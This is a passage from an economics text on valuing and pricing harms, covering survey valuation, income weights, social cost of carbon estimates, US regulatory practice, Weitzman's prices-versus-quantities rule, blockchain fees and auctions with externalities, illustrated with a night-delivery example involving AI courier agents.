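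The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had to write rules for assessing spill damage, so it asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow whether surveys could value that damage reliably. In 1993 the panel concluded that surveys could give a court a reliable enough starting point if they met demanding conditions. Interviewers should question people in person and ask how they would vote on a specific payment. They should remind people that the money would come out of their own budget and that other unspoiled coasts exist, and let them decline to vote. The survey should ask what people would pay to avoid the harm, which gives a lower figure than asking what they would accept to bear it. The panel considered a study unreliable if people's answers did not vary with the size of the harm.

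In 1994 Michael Hanemann offered a fair defense of such surveys against the bird study. Its questions had described the three groups of birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so respondents may have heard three versions of "very few". Later surveys have mostly done better. After the 2010 BP spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Richard Bishop and colleagues (2017) found that households would pay $136 to prevent a shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent a longer one. Critics can still question whether a $17 difference is large enough, which is hard to judge because no theory specifies how much more people ought to care. Such surveys seem good enough to reject a value of zero, which a court would otherwise use for the person in Ohio, but they are a much weaker basis for choosing between a tax of $4 and one of $6.

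### Paying to avoid a harm, or accepting money to bear it

The NOAA panel preferred to ask people what they would pay rather than what compensation they would accept, and this choice makes a large difference to the result. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler (1990), people who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay about $3.

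Loss aversion probably explains much of that gap, since giving something up tends to hurt more than going without it. Two other reasons matter more for harms than for mugs. Income limits what people can pay to avoid a harm, but not what they can demand for accepting it. And no ordinary sum may be enough to make up for losing something that nothing else can replace.

Suppose residents would pay $5 to keep a quiet night but would want $12 to give one up, and a night delivery is worth $8 to the buyer and courier. If couriers have the right to drive at night, the harm is $5 and the delivery should go ahead. If residents have the right to quiet, the harm is $12 and the delivery should not go ahead. Economists cannot choose between the two figures by measuring more carefully, because the choice depends on who holds the right.

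### Whose dollar counts

Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay. Suppose a courier's agent can send vans down either of two streets with ten households each. Households on Hill Street earn $100,000 a year and would each pay $2 to avoid being woken by a van. Households on Mill Street earn $25,000 and would each pay only 50 cents, although the vans disturb their sleep just as much. A tax based on willingness to pay charges $20 per van on Hill Street and $5 on Mill Street, so the agent sends every van down Mill Street.

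Income weights correct for this by giving more weight to a dollar that belongs to a poorer person:

weight = (reference income ÷ household income)^η

The exponent η (eta) describes how quickly an extra dollar loses importance as people get richer. The comparison of the two streets below uses a reference income of $50,000.

| | Hill Street | Mill Street |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with no weights (η = 0) | $20 | $5 |
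| Harm with η = 1 | $10 | $10 |
| Harm with η = 1.4 | $7.60 | $13.20 |

At η = 1 the weights exactly cancel the difference in income. The 2023 version of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to cost-benefit analysis, suggested η = 1.4 for agencies that chose to use weights. That value would send the vans down Hill Street. The Trump administration has gone back to the 2003 version, which has no weights.

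Many economists object that income weights are a clumsy way to help the poor. At η = 1, the courier pays $10 to protect sleep that Mill Street's residents would sell for closer to $5, and they might prefer the cash. This is a good argument if someone gives them the cash, but if nobody does, the unweighted tax sends the vans past their windows. For the risk of death, US agencies have generally avoided the problem by using the same value of a statistical life for rich and poor, which has much the same effect as an income weight.

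### From a tonne of carbon to a dollar figure

The social cost of carbon is the value today of all the future harm from one more tonne of carbon dioxide (CO₂). To estimate it, economists run a model of the climate and the economy twice, the second time with extra emissions. The model calculates how much warming those emissions cause, then the resulting harm, such as lost crops, damaged buildings and illness, and then the value of that harm in money. Suppose an extra billion tonnes leave the world $4 billion a year worse off forever. At a discount rate of 2%, that loss is valued at $200 billion today, because a fund of that size earning 2% interest would pay out $4 billion every year. The social cost is therefore $200 a tonne. Doubling the discount rate to 4% halves the cost to $100 a tonne.

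Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies and also surveyed the studies' authors. These experts thought the published figures too low, partly because most models leave out some kinds of damage. Moore and colleagues then reweighted the estimates to match the experts' views about which models and discount rates were best. Tol (2025), in *Meta-emulation*, used a larger collection of 14,152 estimates and likewise concluded that the literature errs on the low side. (Tol's figures are per tonne of carbon. The table divides them by 3.67 to give the cost per tonne of CO₂.)

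Two recent papers show how much a single change to a model can alter the estimated damage from climate change. *Accounting for ocean impacts nearly doubles the social cost of carbon* (2026) adds damage to reefs, fisheries and ports. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) measures the effect of global temperature on output, where earlier work used each country's own temperature. Global temperature tracks extreme weather much more closely, and the paper's estimate is correspondingly larger.

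| Estimate | Dollars per tonne of CO₂ |
|---|---|
| Most common published value (Tol) | 20–27 |
| Median published value (Moore and colleagues) | 39 |
| US government figure before 2023 | 51 |
| With ocean damage included | 97 |
| Mean published value (Tol) | about 109 |
| Mean published value (Moore and colleagues) | 132 |
| US government figure from 2023, since revoked | 190 |
| Mean after reweighting (Moore and colleagues) | 283 (5–95% range: 32–874) |
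| Bilal and Känzig | over 1,200 |

Slight differences in base years and dollars explain very little of the spread in the estimates. Moore and colleagues found that discounting was the largest single source of variation. Income weights had the largest effect of any structural change, more than doubling the estimates on average, because climate change disproportionately harms poor countries. The means are far above the medians because a minority of models predict very large damage. A figure of $39 is defensible as a typical published estimate, but a corrective tax should equal the average harm across all possibilities, including the very bad ones, so it should be well over $100.

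### What US agencies count in 2026

US agencies had used such estimates since 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). In May 2025 the White House's acting regulatory chief revoked the $190 estimate, leaving no official figure (Chemnick, 2025, *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*). The memo, Clark (2025), *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, tells agencies not to put a money value on greenhouse gas emissions, even where courts require them to count the tonnes, and describes the expected exceptions as "few to none". Where a statute requires some analysis, agencies should normally consider only effects inside the United States, which leaves out most of the people harmed.

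Clark justifies leaving the number out by listing uncertainties, including future growth, the right discount rate and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The spread of estimates shows that the first two uncertainties are real, but the third is not a serious scientific question. Even so, leaving the number out has the same effect as setting it at zero, which is more optimistic than nearly all the estimates in Tol's collection. Only about 1% of them are below zero.

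The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) extended the practice to human health on 12 January 2026 when, in a rule on gas turbines, it stopped giving a dollar value to the benefits of reducing ozone and fine particles (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Environmental Justice Tracker*, 2026). The agency said its earlier figures had given a false sense of precision. A spokesperson said that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering" the effect on health (Axios, *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026), and the EPA has promised to resume monetizing these benefits once its models meet "rigorous" standards.

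The EPA's concern about precision is reasonable, since its best studies of deaths from fine particles sometimes differ by a factor of two or more. But in 2024 its own Science Advisory Board had recommended combining those studies into one estimate with a proper range around it, which would show the uncertainty without giving up the estimate. The agency also still gives dollar figures for costs, which are uncertain too. Resources for the Future notes that in the turbine analysis, the EPA devotes six lines to uncertainty in costs and acknowledges that its cost figures may be too high.

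A second example is the EPA's February 2026 repeal of stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals from coal plants. EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Repeal of Amendments* (2026) estimates that the repeal will save the power industry $670 million over ten years, and reports that whole amount as the net benefit. It lists up to about 1,500 extra pounds of mercury a year as a "non-monetized" harm. When the agency introduced the limits in 2024, it estimated $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits against $860 million in costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards*. On those figures, the repeal would still have a net benefit of $430 million, so leaving out the health and climate values changed the size of the net benefit but not whether there was one.

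For larger rules, these values can determine whether the estimated net benefit is positive or negative. In September 2026 the EPA repealed its greenhouse gas standards for power plants. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published that November, estimates that the lost health benefits are worth more than double the savings the EPA claimed from the repeal, before counting any damage to the climate.

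### When agents optimise against the estimates

So far, mostly officials have used these estimates, and they can read a note about mercury and give it some weight. An AI agent that minimises a bill responds only to what is on the bill. It can also compare hundreds of options for every delivery, which makes errors in the prices matter more.

Errors in estimating harm cause problems even when they cancel out on average. Suppose a trip on any of a hundred routes across town does $5 of harm, but the town charges drivers according to estimates that range from $3 to $7. Drivers who choose their routes out of habit pay about the right amount on average. An agent that looks for the cheapest route will find one with a $3 charge. The town's records then show a 40% fall in damage, although each trip still does $5 of harm.

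The problem is worse when a whole category of harm has no price. Suppose a town charges for noise but not for exhaust fumes or crash risk, and a courier's agent can choose between the direct route and a long, fast detour past the edge of town. The parcel is valuable enough that the van will make the trip whichever route the agent chooses.

| | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Extra fuel and time | $0 | $1 |
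| Noise (charged) | $4 | $1 |
| Fumes and crash risk (not charged) | $1 | $5 |
| **Extra cost to the courier** | **$4** | **$2** |
| **Damage the town measures** | **$4** | **$1** |
| **Real damage** | **$5** | **$6** |

The agent takes the detour. Measured damage falls by 75%, but real damage rises by 20%. Without a charge, the agent would have taken the direct route, because the detour costs $1 more in fuel and time. Pricing noise accurately has therefore left the town worse off than not pricing it. This can happen without anyone intending it, and even if the agent doesn't know that fumes exist.

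This problem is much older than AI. After 1970, many American power plants met limits on local air pollution by building very tall chimneys, which carried the sulphur dioxide farther downwind, where it contributed to acid rain. Regulators had time to notice because a chimney takes years to plan and build, but software can find a detour on the day a charge takes effect, and every courier that uses the same software will find it too.

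The town can prevent this without an exact price for fumes and crash risk. If it charges a fraction k of the true harm, the direct route costs the courier 4 + k and the detour costs 2 + 5k, so the direct route is cheaper whenever k is more than one half. An estimate that is 40% too low would be enough, even if it came from a survey that Diamond and Hausman would reject as evidence in court.

Some omissions do less damage because the missing harm comes from the same source as the priced one. Going by the figures in *Damage to the ocean nearly doubles economic cost of climate change* (Jacobo, 2026), a carbon price that ignores the ocean is about $46 a tonne too low. But an agent cannot emit CO₂ that harms only the ocean, so even the low price gives it a reason to emit less. Omissions do more damage when an agent can trade one harm for another, as with fumes and noise, or carbon and mercury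 when it chooses between fuels. An agent that maximised only the dollar figures in an analysis like the EPA's would accept any amount of mercury to save a dollar.

A town won't think of every category of harm in advance, so it also needs to measure some things it doesn't charge for. If noise charges drop by three quarters in a month while traffic on the bypass doubles, the town should investigate the bypass before concluding that the tax has worked.

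## Setting a price or setting a limit when costs are uncertain

A town that knows exactly how much harm a van does can still set the wrong tax, because it also needs to know what the deliveries are worth. The $4 tax came from setting the harm of one more delivery, q dollars, equal to the gain from it, 12 − 2q. Buyers and couriers know that gain fairly well and their agents act on it, but the town has to guess. If it guesses correctly, a $4 tax and a limit of four deliveries a night both result in four deliveries. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which to choose when the guess may be wrong.

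### Two streets

Suppose each delivery is worth $2 more than the town expected in busy months and $2 less in slack months, and the town must set its rule before it knows which kind of month is coming. Under a limit of four, the agents make four deliveries a night all year. Under a $4 tax, they make five in busy months and three in slack ones. The best numbers are about 4.7 and 3.3, so the tax comes closer than the limit, although it makes deliveries vary slightly too much.

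The next street has a hospital. Deliveries there are worth more (one more is worth 28 − 2q dollars), but patients wake easily, so one more delivery does 5q dollars of harm. The best number of deliveries is again four on average, and the matching tax is $20. Volume under the tax again swings between five and three, but here the best numbers are about 4.3 and 3.7, so a limit of four comes closer than the tax.

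| Street and rule | Deliveries a night, busy / slack months | Average total welfare a night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary street, limit of four | 4 / 4 | $24.00 |
| Ordinary street, $4 tax | 5 / 3 | $24.50 |
| Hospital street, limit of four | 4 / 4 | $56.00 |
| Hospital street, $20 tax | 5 / 3 | $54.50 |

In general, let the gain from one more delivery fall with slope b and the harm rise with slope d. A shock u, with average zero and variance s², moves the gain up or down. The best number of deliveries then moves by u/(b + d). A limit doesn't move, so it misses by that amount. Under a tax the number moves by u/b, which is too far by du/(b(b + d)). Missing the best number by x costs (b + d)x²/2, the area of the triangle between the two lines. Subtracting the tax's average loss from the limit's gives

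advantage of a price over a limit = s²(b − d) / (2b²)

Both streets have b = 2 and s² = 4. The price is better by 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 on the ordinary street, where d = 1, and the limit is better by 4 × 3/8 = 1.5 beside the hospital, where d = 5, as in the table. An extra van on the ordinary street does only slightly more harm than the one before, so the town can set a price and leave the number of vans to people who know what a delivery is worth. The number matters a great deal beside the hospital, so the town should set a limit there. Weitzman's own example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the cheapest planes, but perhaps too few of them.

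Uncertainty about the harm drops out of the formula because neither rule responds to it, so it causes the same loss under both. This changes if harm and demand rise together. On warm nights, for example, people may order more and also sleep with their windows open, so a tax would let in extra vans when they do the most damage. Weitzman also noted that setting the right price takes the same knowledge as setting the right quantity, and so rejected the common argument that taxes require less information.

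### When one more attempt costs almost nothing

Because the formula divides by b², small values of b have large effects. If b is 0.1 on the ordinary street, the gain from one more delivery hardly falls as deliveries increase. A surprise of only 20 cents, a tenth of the earlier one, then moves the volume under a tax from four deliveries to either six or two, and the limit is better by $1.80 a night. Weitzman warned that when marginal costs are nearly flat, the smallest miscalculation produces far too much or far too little. He leaned towards limits when the regulator is unsure of the slopes themselves, because a badly chosen price can lead to much larger errors.

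AI agents may make such cases common. Each extra van trip needs a driver, but an agent can send another offer, query or bid for almost nothing, so setting a fee even a fraction of a cent too low might result in an enormous number of them. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have tested it in a market of language-model agents.

The closest evidence comes from simpler trading bots on blockchains, which are shared ledgers whose users pay for the computing capacity their transactions use. Some bots send transactions without knowing whether a price gap exists between exchanges, and trade only if one does. *Blockspace Under Pressure* (Wang, Saraf and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest that bots keep joining until none makes a profit. If the gaps are worth $100 in total, bots would make about 10,000 attempts at one cent each, or about 5,000 at two cents each.

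In March 2024 an upgrade made transactions much cheaper on Base, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain, and Base then expanded its capacity. By June 2025 blind attempts were using 184 times as much capacity as before, while all other use had grown about elevenfold. Base then tried both instruments:

- It cut its capacity target by 29%. Over the next 30 days blind attempts fell by 34%, but other use fell by 24%, so the limit hit ordinary users nearly as hard.
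- It later raised its minimum fee several times. Blind attempts fell by 28% between October 2025 and February 2026, although Wang and colleagues note that other causes may have contributed.

*To Wait or To Probe* (2026) found that blind attempts used about 21% of Base's capacity, compared with 1.3% for successful trades of this kind. Blind attempts also rose again temporarily in late January, when trading opportunities surged, even though the fee was higher by then. This fits Weitzman's model, in which volume under a price varies with demand. Neither study compares welfare under a fee with welfare under a limit, so the evidence shows large swings in volume but not that a limit is better.

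Ndiaye, in *Blockchain Price vs. Quantity Controls* (2024), draws the opposite conclusion from a similar fact. Ndiaye cites an estimate that a 1% rise in Ethereum's fee cuts demand for space in the next block of transactions by about 12.6%, and argues that this favours a fee, because the space used can then follow demand. The two arguments are compatible. Ndiaye describes the cost of processing one more Ethereum transaction as essentially constant, which puts d near zero. With d = 0, the price has an advantage of s²/(2b), which also grows as b shrinks. Cheap expansion therefore increases the loss from making the wrong choice, but which choice is wrong depends on how fast the harm rises. Digitopoly's *Buterin on blockchain transaction fee economics* (2018) recounts how Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, used the same rule to think about fees and limits on block size.

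### Rate limits, permits and fees

Online services often control automated traffic with rate limits, which cap how many requests each user can make in a given time. These caps don't give more requests to the users who need them most. Suppose a town limits deliveries in the same way, and six parcels are waiting whose delivery would bring gains of $11, $9, $7, $5, $3 and $1. One courier company has the first four and another has the last two. If the town allows each company two deliveries, the gains total $24. If it instead gives each company two permits and lets their agents trade, the second company sells both of its permits for between $3 and $5 each, and the four most valuable parcels are delivered, which raises the total to $32 with the same noise from four vans.

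A $4 tax also selects those four parcels, but the couriers pay $16 in tax, which they would keep if the permits were free. The town could collect the same $16 by auctioning the permits. Weitzman showed that the advantage of a price over separate quotas grows with the number of producers whose costs vary independently. The advantage shrinks if their costs move together, as they might if every courier rented its agents from the same AI company.

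Rate limits also require knowing which agents belong to the same company. If the rule is two requests a minute per agent, a company can get around it by starting a thousand agents. Permits avoid this problem, because copying an agent does not copy its permits.

There is still a good argument for limits on each user. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Kang, 2026) studies a regulator who knows the average harm per unit but not who causes most of it. The regulator can set any schedule of prices and chooses the one that gives the best result in the worst case. For a harmful activity, that is a ceiling on each person's use, with no charge below it, because in the worst case the heaviest users do all the harm, and a tax still leaves them as the heaviest users. But if the regulator knows that heavy users tend to do less harm per unit, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best. That could be true of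 couriers if the busiest ones have the quietest vans. The result deserves more weight the more plausible the worst case is, and the ceiling fails if one user can pose as many.

Trading permits can also shift harm from one place to another. If Hill Street and Mill Street have four permits each and couriers can swap them, all eight vans may end up on Mill Street. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* (Williams, 2002) shows that fixed limits can work better than tradable permits in cases like this. When the benefit of limiting harm in one place does not depend on what happens in the other, tradable permits are never the best choice among prices, fixed limits and tradable permits.

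### Ceilings, floors and charges that change

A town can also combine a price with a limit, an idea from *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976). The town issues four permits a night for the ordinary street and offers to sell more at a ceiling price and buy permits back at a floor price. Without those offers, a permit would cost $6 in busy months and $2 in slack ones. With a ceiling of $4.67 and a floor of $3.33, the couriers buy an extra two-thirds of a permit a night, on average, in busy months and sell back the same amount in slack ones. They then make the best number of deliveries in both, and average welfare is $24.67, slightly above the $24.50 from the tax.

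The match is perfect only because the example has two kinds of month. With more kinds of surprise, a well-chosen combination still does at least as well as a tax or a limit alone, because both are special cases of it, as Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*. The scheme is a tax if the ceiling equals the floor, and a limit if the two are so far apart that neither ever applies.

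A regulator can also keep changing the charge. Ethereum raises its minimum fee by up to 12.5% after a block of transactions that uses more capacity than intended, and lowers it by up to 12.5% after one that uses less. Six full blocks in a row double the fee. Weitzman pointed out in 1974 that the choice between a price and a limit would no longer matter if a regulator could adjust its rule continually and producers responded at once. Agents can respond within seconds, so they come closer to meeting that condition than factories did. The regulator will probably get its information more slowly. For example, a meter can measure noise every night, but the effects of months of bad sleep take longer to appear.

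Pizer and Prest, in *Prices versus Quantities with Policy Updating* (2016), find that when companies can save permits for later, today's permit price depends on the price they expect in the future. A government that seeks the public good and updates the number of permits as it learns can use these expectations to reach the best outcome in every period. In Weitzman's 2018 model, however, the regulator cannot revise anything until the end of a cycle, and either a fixed price or a fixed quantity always beats permits that companies can save or borrow. Allowing companies to save permits therefore seems worthwhile mainly where the regulator updates promptly and sensibly.

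### Payments that depend on the outcome

Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, propose a payment whose price depends on what everyone's actions turn out to cause:

payment to participant i = (aᵢ − A) × p(Ω)

Here aᵢ is how much the participant did, A is the average across all participants, and Ω is an outcome that anyone can observe, such as the noise level. The price p(Ω) is the value to society of a little more of the activity, given that outcome, so it is negative when the activity does harm. Suppose last month's meter readings imply that one more delivery would have done $5 of harm, and the companies averaged 50 deliveries each. A company that made 70 pays $100, and one that made 30 receives $100. Payments across all participants always add up to zero.

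A company has to book its vans before it knows the charge, so its agent must forecast the charge. If the agent expects a noisy month, it forecasts a high charge and books fewer vans. The regulator doesn't need to know anyone's costs or beliefs. Andrei and Garlappi prove that this scheme gives the best result attainable while everyone's information stays private, and that it does better than a tax fixed in advance. One of their examples is an AI arms race, in which companies invest in AI to take customers from one another. Under the scheme, companies that invest more than the average would pay those that invest less.

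The proof assumes so many participants that none of them affects the average. With three companies, an extra delivery raises the average by a third of a delivery, so the company that makes it pays only two-thirds of the charge. A single company would pay nothing, because its own deliveries would be the average. The town still has to put a value on lost sleep to choose p(Ω), though it no longer has to guess what deliveries are worth. The money goes from some couriers to others, so the residents receive none of it.

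### A cap on the power AI companies use

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, January 2026) proposes tradable permits for AI companies. The permits would cover the power used for inference (running finished models for customers) but not for training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap there would damage research. Each year a public body would give permits to every company above a certain size, measured in computation. The permits would be free so that companies have less reason to move abroad. Companies could sell or save their permits, and would face heavy penalties for using more power than their permits covered.

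A company's allowances equal its output times a benchmark times an adjustment factor. Output is the number of arithmetic operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per operation. The adjustment factor can reward clean energy, for example. If the benchmark is 10 units of power per operation, a company that needs 8 can sell a fifth of its allowances, and one that needs 12 has to buy a fifth more.

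The main theorem concerns how much computation a company chooses. If the company uses x operations, its loss from imperfect performance is 1/xᵏ, where k describes how quickly extra computation helps. Each operation costs a, so the best number of operations is (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If allowances trade at a price r per operation, each operation also uses an allowance the company could have sold. The cost per operation rises to a + r, and the best number falls to (k/(a + r))^(1/(k+1)). For example, when k = 1, a = 1 and r = 3, the company uses half as much computation as it would without the allowance price.

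The proof is correct but shows little about caps, because it assumes the allowance price instead of deriving it from supply and demand. The number of allowances affects how many a company buys or sells but not how much it computes, so a tax of r would reduce computation by the same amount. A real cap creates a price by making allowances scarce. This scheme works more like an efficiency standard and may not make them scarce. Companies that compute more receive more allowances, so the total can grow with the industry, and if most companies beat the benchmark, the price could fall close to zero.

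For carbon emissions, Weitzman's rule also favours a tax over a cap. He explains in his 2018 paper that five or ten years of emissions add very little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each extra tonne does about the same harm as the last and d is close to zero. The harm from straining a local electricity grid, however, can rise steeply once demand approaches what the grid can supply, so a limit makes more sense there, or a charge on the capacity that companies reserve. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff that makes large data centres pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less. This discourages companies from reserving power they may never need, which other customers might otherwise end up paying for.

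## Auctions whose outcomes harm losing bidders and outsiders

When a town auctions delivery permits, it sets the number of vans on a street, and the auction decides whose vans they are. If some couriers' vans are louder, or if one courier's vans get in another's way, residents and losing bidders care who wins. Auction theorists call this an allocative externality, a gain or loss that depends on who gets the item for sale. In principle, an auction can take it into account if the people affected can report how much they would gain or lose from each outcome.

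### What each bidder pays under the VCG rule

The standard method is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves. Every bidder reports what each possible outcome is worth to it, including those in which somebody else wins. The auctioneer chooses the outcome with the highest total and charges each bidder the loss that its presence causes to the others:

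payment by i = (others' best total if i were absent) − (others' total in the chosen outcome)

Suppose couriers A and B share a loading yard and bid for a single night permit. If A wins, A gains $10, but its vans block B's loading bay and B loses $5. If B wins, B gains $8 and A loses $1. B should win because the combined gain is then $7 (8 − 1), compared with $5 (10 − 5) if A wins. B pays $11 because its participation leaves A with a $1 loss instead of a $10 gain. B therefore loses $3 overall, but it still prefers to win because it would lose $5 if A won. A pays nothing because B would also have won without A.

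B does best by reporting honestly. After the payment, B is left with the total for everybody minus a sum that depends only on A's report, so B wants the auctioneer to maximise the true total. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) explains that the rule works even when the outcome harms losing bidders, as long as each bidder knows its own gains and losses.

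Ordinary auctions handle these harms less well. With only A and B, a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid, gives the same result as VCG. With three bidders, what a bidder will pay depends on who it thinks would win otherwise. In an example adapted from Jehiel and Moldovanu, firms D, E and F would each gain $10 from winning. If D or E won, the other would lose $6 and F would lose $4. If F won, D and E would lose $2 each. If D and E expect to compete with each other, one of them wins at a price of $16, and total welfare is $10 − $6 − $4 = $0. If D and F expect to be the main rivals, F wins at $12, and total welfare is $10 − $2 − $2 = $6. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the one that raises more money leaves the firms and the seller worse off in total.

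### What an outsider has to pay

The VCG formula counts only people who submit reports as "the others". Suppose C is a nursing home beside the yard. B's vans are loud, and C's residents would lose $9 worth of sleep if B won. B's victory is then worth 8 − 1 − 9 = −2 and A's is still worth 5, so A should win. But if C isn't in the auction, B still wins, and the town collects $11 from an outcome that leaves people $2 worse off in total.

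If C does submit a report, A wins and C pays $2, because C's report lowers the total value to A and B from $7 to $5. The charge stops C from exaggerating its loss. If C stood to lose only $1, B should win by $6 to $5, and C would have to pay $2 to avoid that $1 loss. Still, C never wanted a permit and has to pay to keep the quiet it already had. A nursing home with no spare money, or no agent to file the report, will still be left out.

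If the harm is spread out, the residents pay nothing. Nine residents who would each lose $1 also make A win, but none of them changes the result alone. This makes harm easy to fake. Suppose nobody lives near the yard, and A's owner invents two residents who each claim a loss of $3. Either claim is enough to beat B without the other, so neither invented resident pays. A pays $7 and gains $3, when it would have lost $1 under honest reporting. Rate limits have the same weakness, because one owner can run many agents.

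### Collecting money from bidders who get nothing

VCG is designed to maximize total value, but a seller who wants revenue can earn more by exploiting what bidders fear. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) begins with Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these missiles but strongly preferred that nobody else have them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 the United States gave it $350 million in economic aid and another $350 million towards dismantling them. Russia is thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt. In a similar case, China agreed not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries, and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China.

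The same structure appears when a patent holder licenses its patent to one of several competitors, or when a government decides where to put a hazardous plant. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996) add the example of employers competing for a star baseball player.

In most auction models, a buyer who walks away gets zero. Here a buyer who walks away still suffers from whoever wins, so its outside option depends on what the seller does next. The seller can therefore announce that if a buyer stays out, the good will go to whichever rival would hurt that buyer most. When everybody knows everybody's values, Jehiel and colleagues prove that the most a seller can collect is

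revenue = Σ (each buyer's worst possible loss) + max(0, highest net value of a sale)

The net value of a sale is the winner's gain minus the harm to the other buyers. For A and B, this is $1 + $5 + $7 = $13, compared with $11 under VCG.

When the harms are large, the seller earns the most by selling nothing. Suppose three countries would each gain 4 from buying a weapon and would each lose 3 if another country got it. In an ordinary auction, each would bid up to 7, because winning brings 4 and avoids a loss of 3. The seller collects 7, but the sale makes the four parties worse off by 2 in total. If the seller instead takes 3 from each country and destroys the weapon, it collects 9. Each country ends up 3 worse off either way.

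The seller must be able to make credible threats, and all the buyers must be able to pay. The outcome then maximises the combined payoff of the seller and the buyers, which is an advantage over the ordinary auction. But the payments leave the buyers as badly off as if the outcome they feared most had happened, and harm to anyone without money doesn't count. In the night-delivery example, a courier with no parcel to deliver could collect up to $5 from the residents by threatening to drive past.

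### When only the bidder knows how much harm it does

VCG requires C to report its own loss, but B may be the only one who knows how loud its vans are, so C cannot say how much it would lose if B won. Economists call values interdependent when one party's private information affects what an outcome is worth to another.

Jehiel and colleagues analyze an auction with two buyers. Each knows how much it values the good and how much harm it would do to the other by winning, and both figures are equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. The most profitable auction sells to the buyer with the higher value, provided that value is at least 75 cents, compared with 50 cents if winning did no harm. Each buyer pays at least 37.5 cents, even if it has no chance of winning. The seller uses only the average harm, 50 cents, and ignores what each buyer knows about the harm it would do. So a buyer who values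 the good at 80 cents and would do $1 of harm can win, although the sale causes a net loss of 20 cents.

The seller has no way to use this information. If a loud courier and a quiet one would profit equally from winning, they will make the same choice when offered the same options, because the noise harms neither of them. The town could offer a lower price and a smaller chance of winning to anyone who admits to being loud, but a loud courier with enough to gain from winning would claim to be quiet.

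Jehiel and Moldovanu (1998), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove a much more general result. A company often knows several relevant things, such as its costs on each of two routes. One of their theorems covers the case where each piece of information also affects other people. Suppose a company can send its vans along River Road and earn r, or along Main Road and earn m, and only the company knows r and m. More business on River Road means more trips past people's houses, so residents there lose half of r. Main Road has no residents. River Road is therefore better for everyone together if r/2 is greater than m. But the town can only set a charge for using River Road. If the charge is $5, the company will choose River Road if r − 5 is greater than m.

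| Earnings on River Road (r) | Earnings on Main Road (m) | Company's choice with a $5 charge | Best choice overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $12 | River Road (15 against 12) | Main Road (10 against 12) |
| $6 | $2 | Main Road (1 against 2) | River Road (3 against 2) |

The charge is too low for a busy company and too high for a slow one, and no other fixed charge gets every case right. Asking the company for r beforehand wouldn't help, because it would name whichever figure led to the lowest charge. In general, an efficient rule can exist only if

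(company's gain from one more unit of r) ÷ (its gain from one more unit of m) = (society's gain from one more unit of r) ÷ (society's gain from one more unit of m)

Here the left side is 1 and the right side is one half. Jehiel and Moldovanu show that the two sides are equal only by coincidence, except in special cases such as private values, where nobody's information affects anyone else's valuation and VCG works.

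The theorem assumes that at least one party's information has two or more dimensions, and that what one party knows is statistically unrelated to what the others know. If each party knows only a single number, an efficient rule can exist as long as that number raises private and social gains in the same order across outcomes. McLean and Postlewaite showed that small extra payments can restore honest reporting when each agent holds very little of the relevant information. *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (Daddario, McLean and Postlewaite, 2023) extends this approach to matching buyers with sellers when one match can harm others. The condition that each agent holds little information might fit a street where every resident knows a little about the noise, but it doesn't fit B, which alone knows about its vans. The theorem also shows only that no rule can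 get every case right, not how large the errors must be.

The theorem still applies when the objective includes outsiders. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2003), in *The Design of an Efficient Private Industry*, consider a government that awards production rights to one or both of two firms, or produces the good itself. The government counts the benefit to consumers, who don't bid. If each firm privately knows both its fixed cost and its cost per unit, every procedure sometimes picks the wrong number of producers. It can pick too many or too few, so a simple correction such as "always license one more firm" won't fix the mistakes.

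Delaying the final payment might help. If the town could see the company's takings first, it could charge half of what River Road earned, and the company would choose correctly every time. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, proves that an efficient procedure exists if participants observe their own payoffs before the final payments. They report these payoffs, and each receives a payment based on the others' reports. Jehiel and Moldovanu object that participants then gain nothing from reporting honestly, because each report affects only the others' payments, and that a malicious bidder could lie to hurt a competitor. This objection is strong where payoffs are private, but much weaker where a noise meter or a sales record can replace the report.

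### Three ways to count the nursing home

The town could count C's loss even if C doesn't bid. A regulator could enter an estimate of the harm, a trustee could bid on C's behalf, or the town could bar B from winning before the auction starts. We assume the town can leave the permit unsold.

| Rule | Winner | A pays | B pays | C's side pays | Town collects | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
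| VCG without C | B | $0 | $11 | $0 | $11 | −$2 |
| Regulator enters $9 | A | $5 | $0 | $0 | $5 | $5 |
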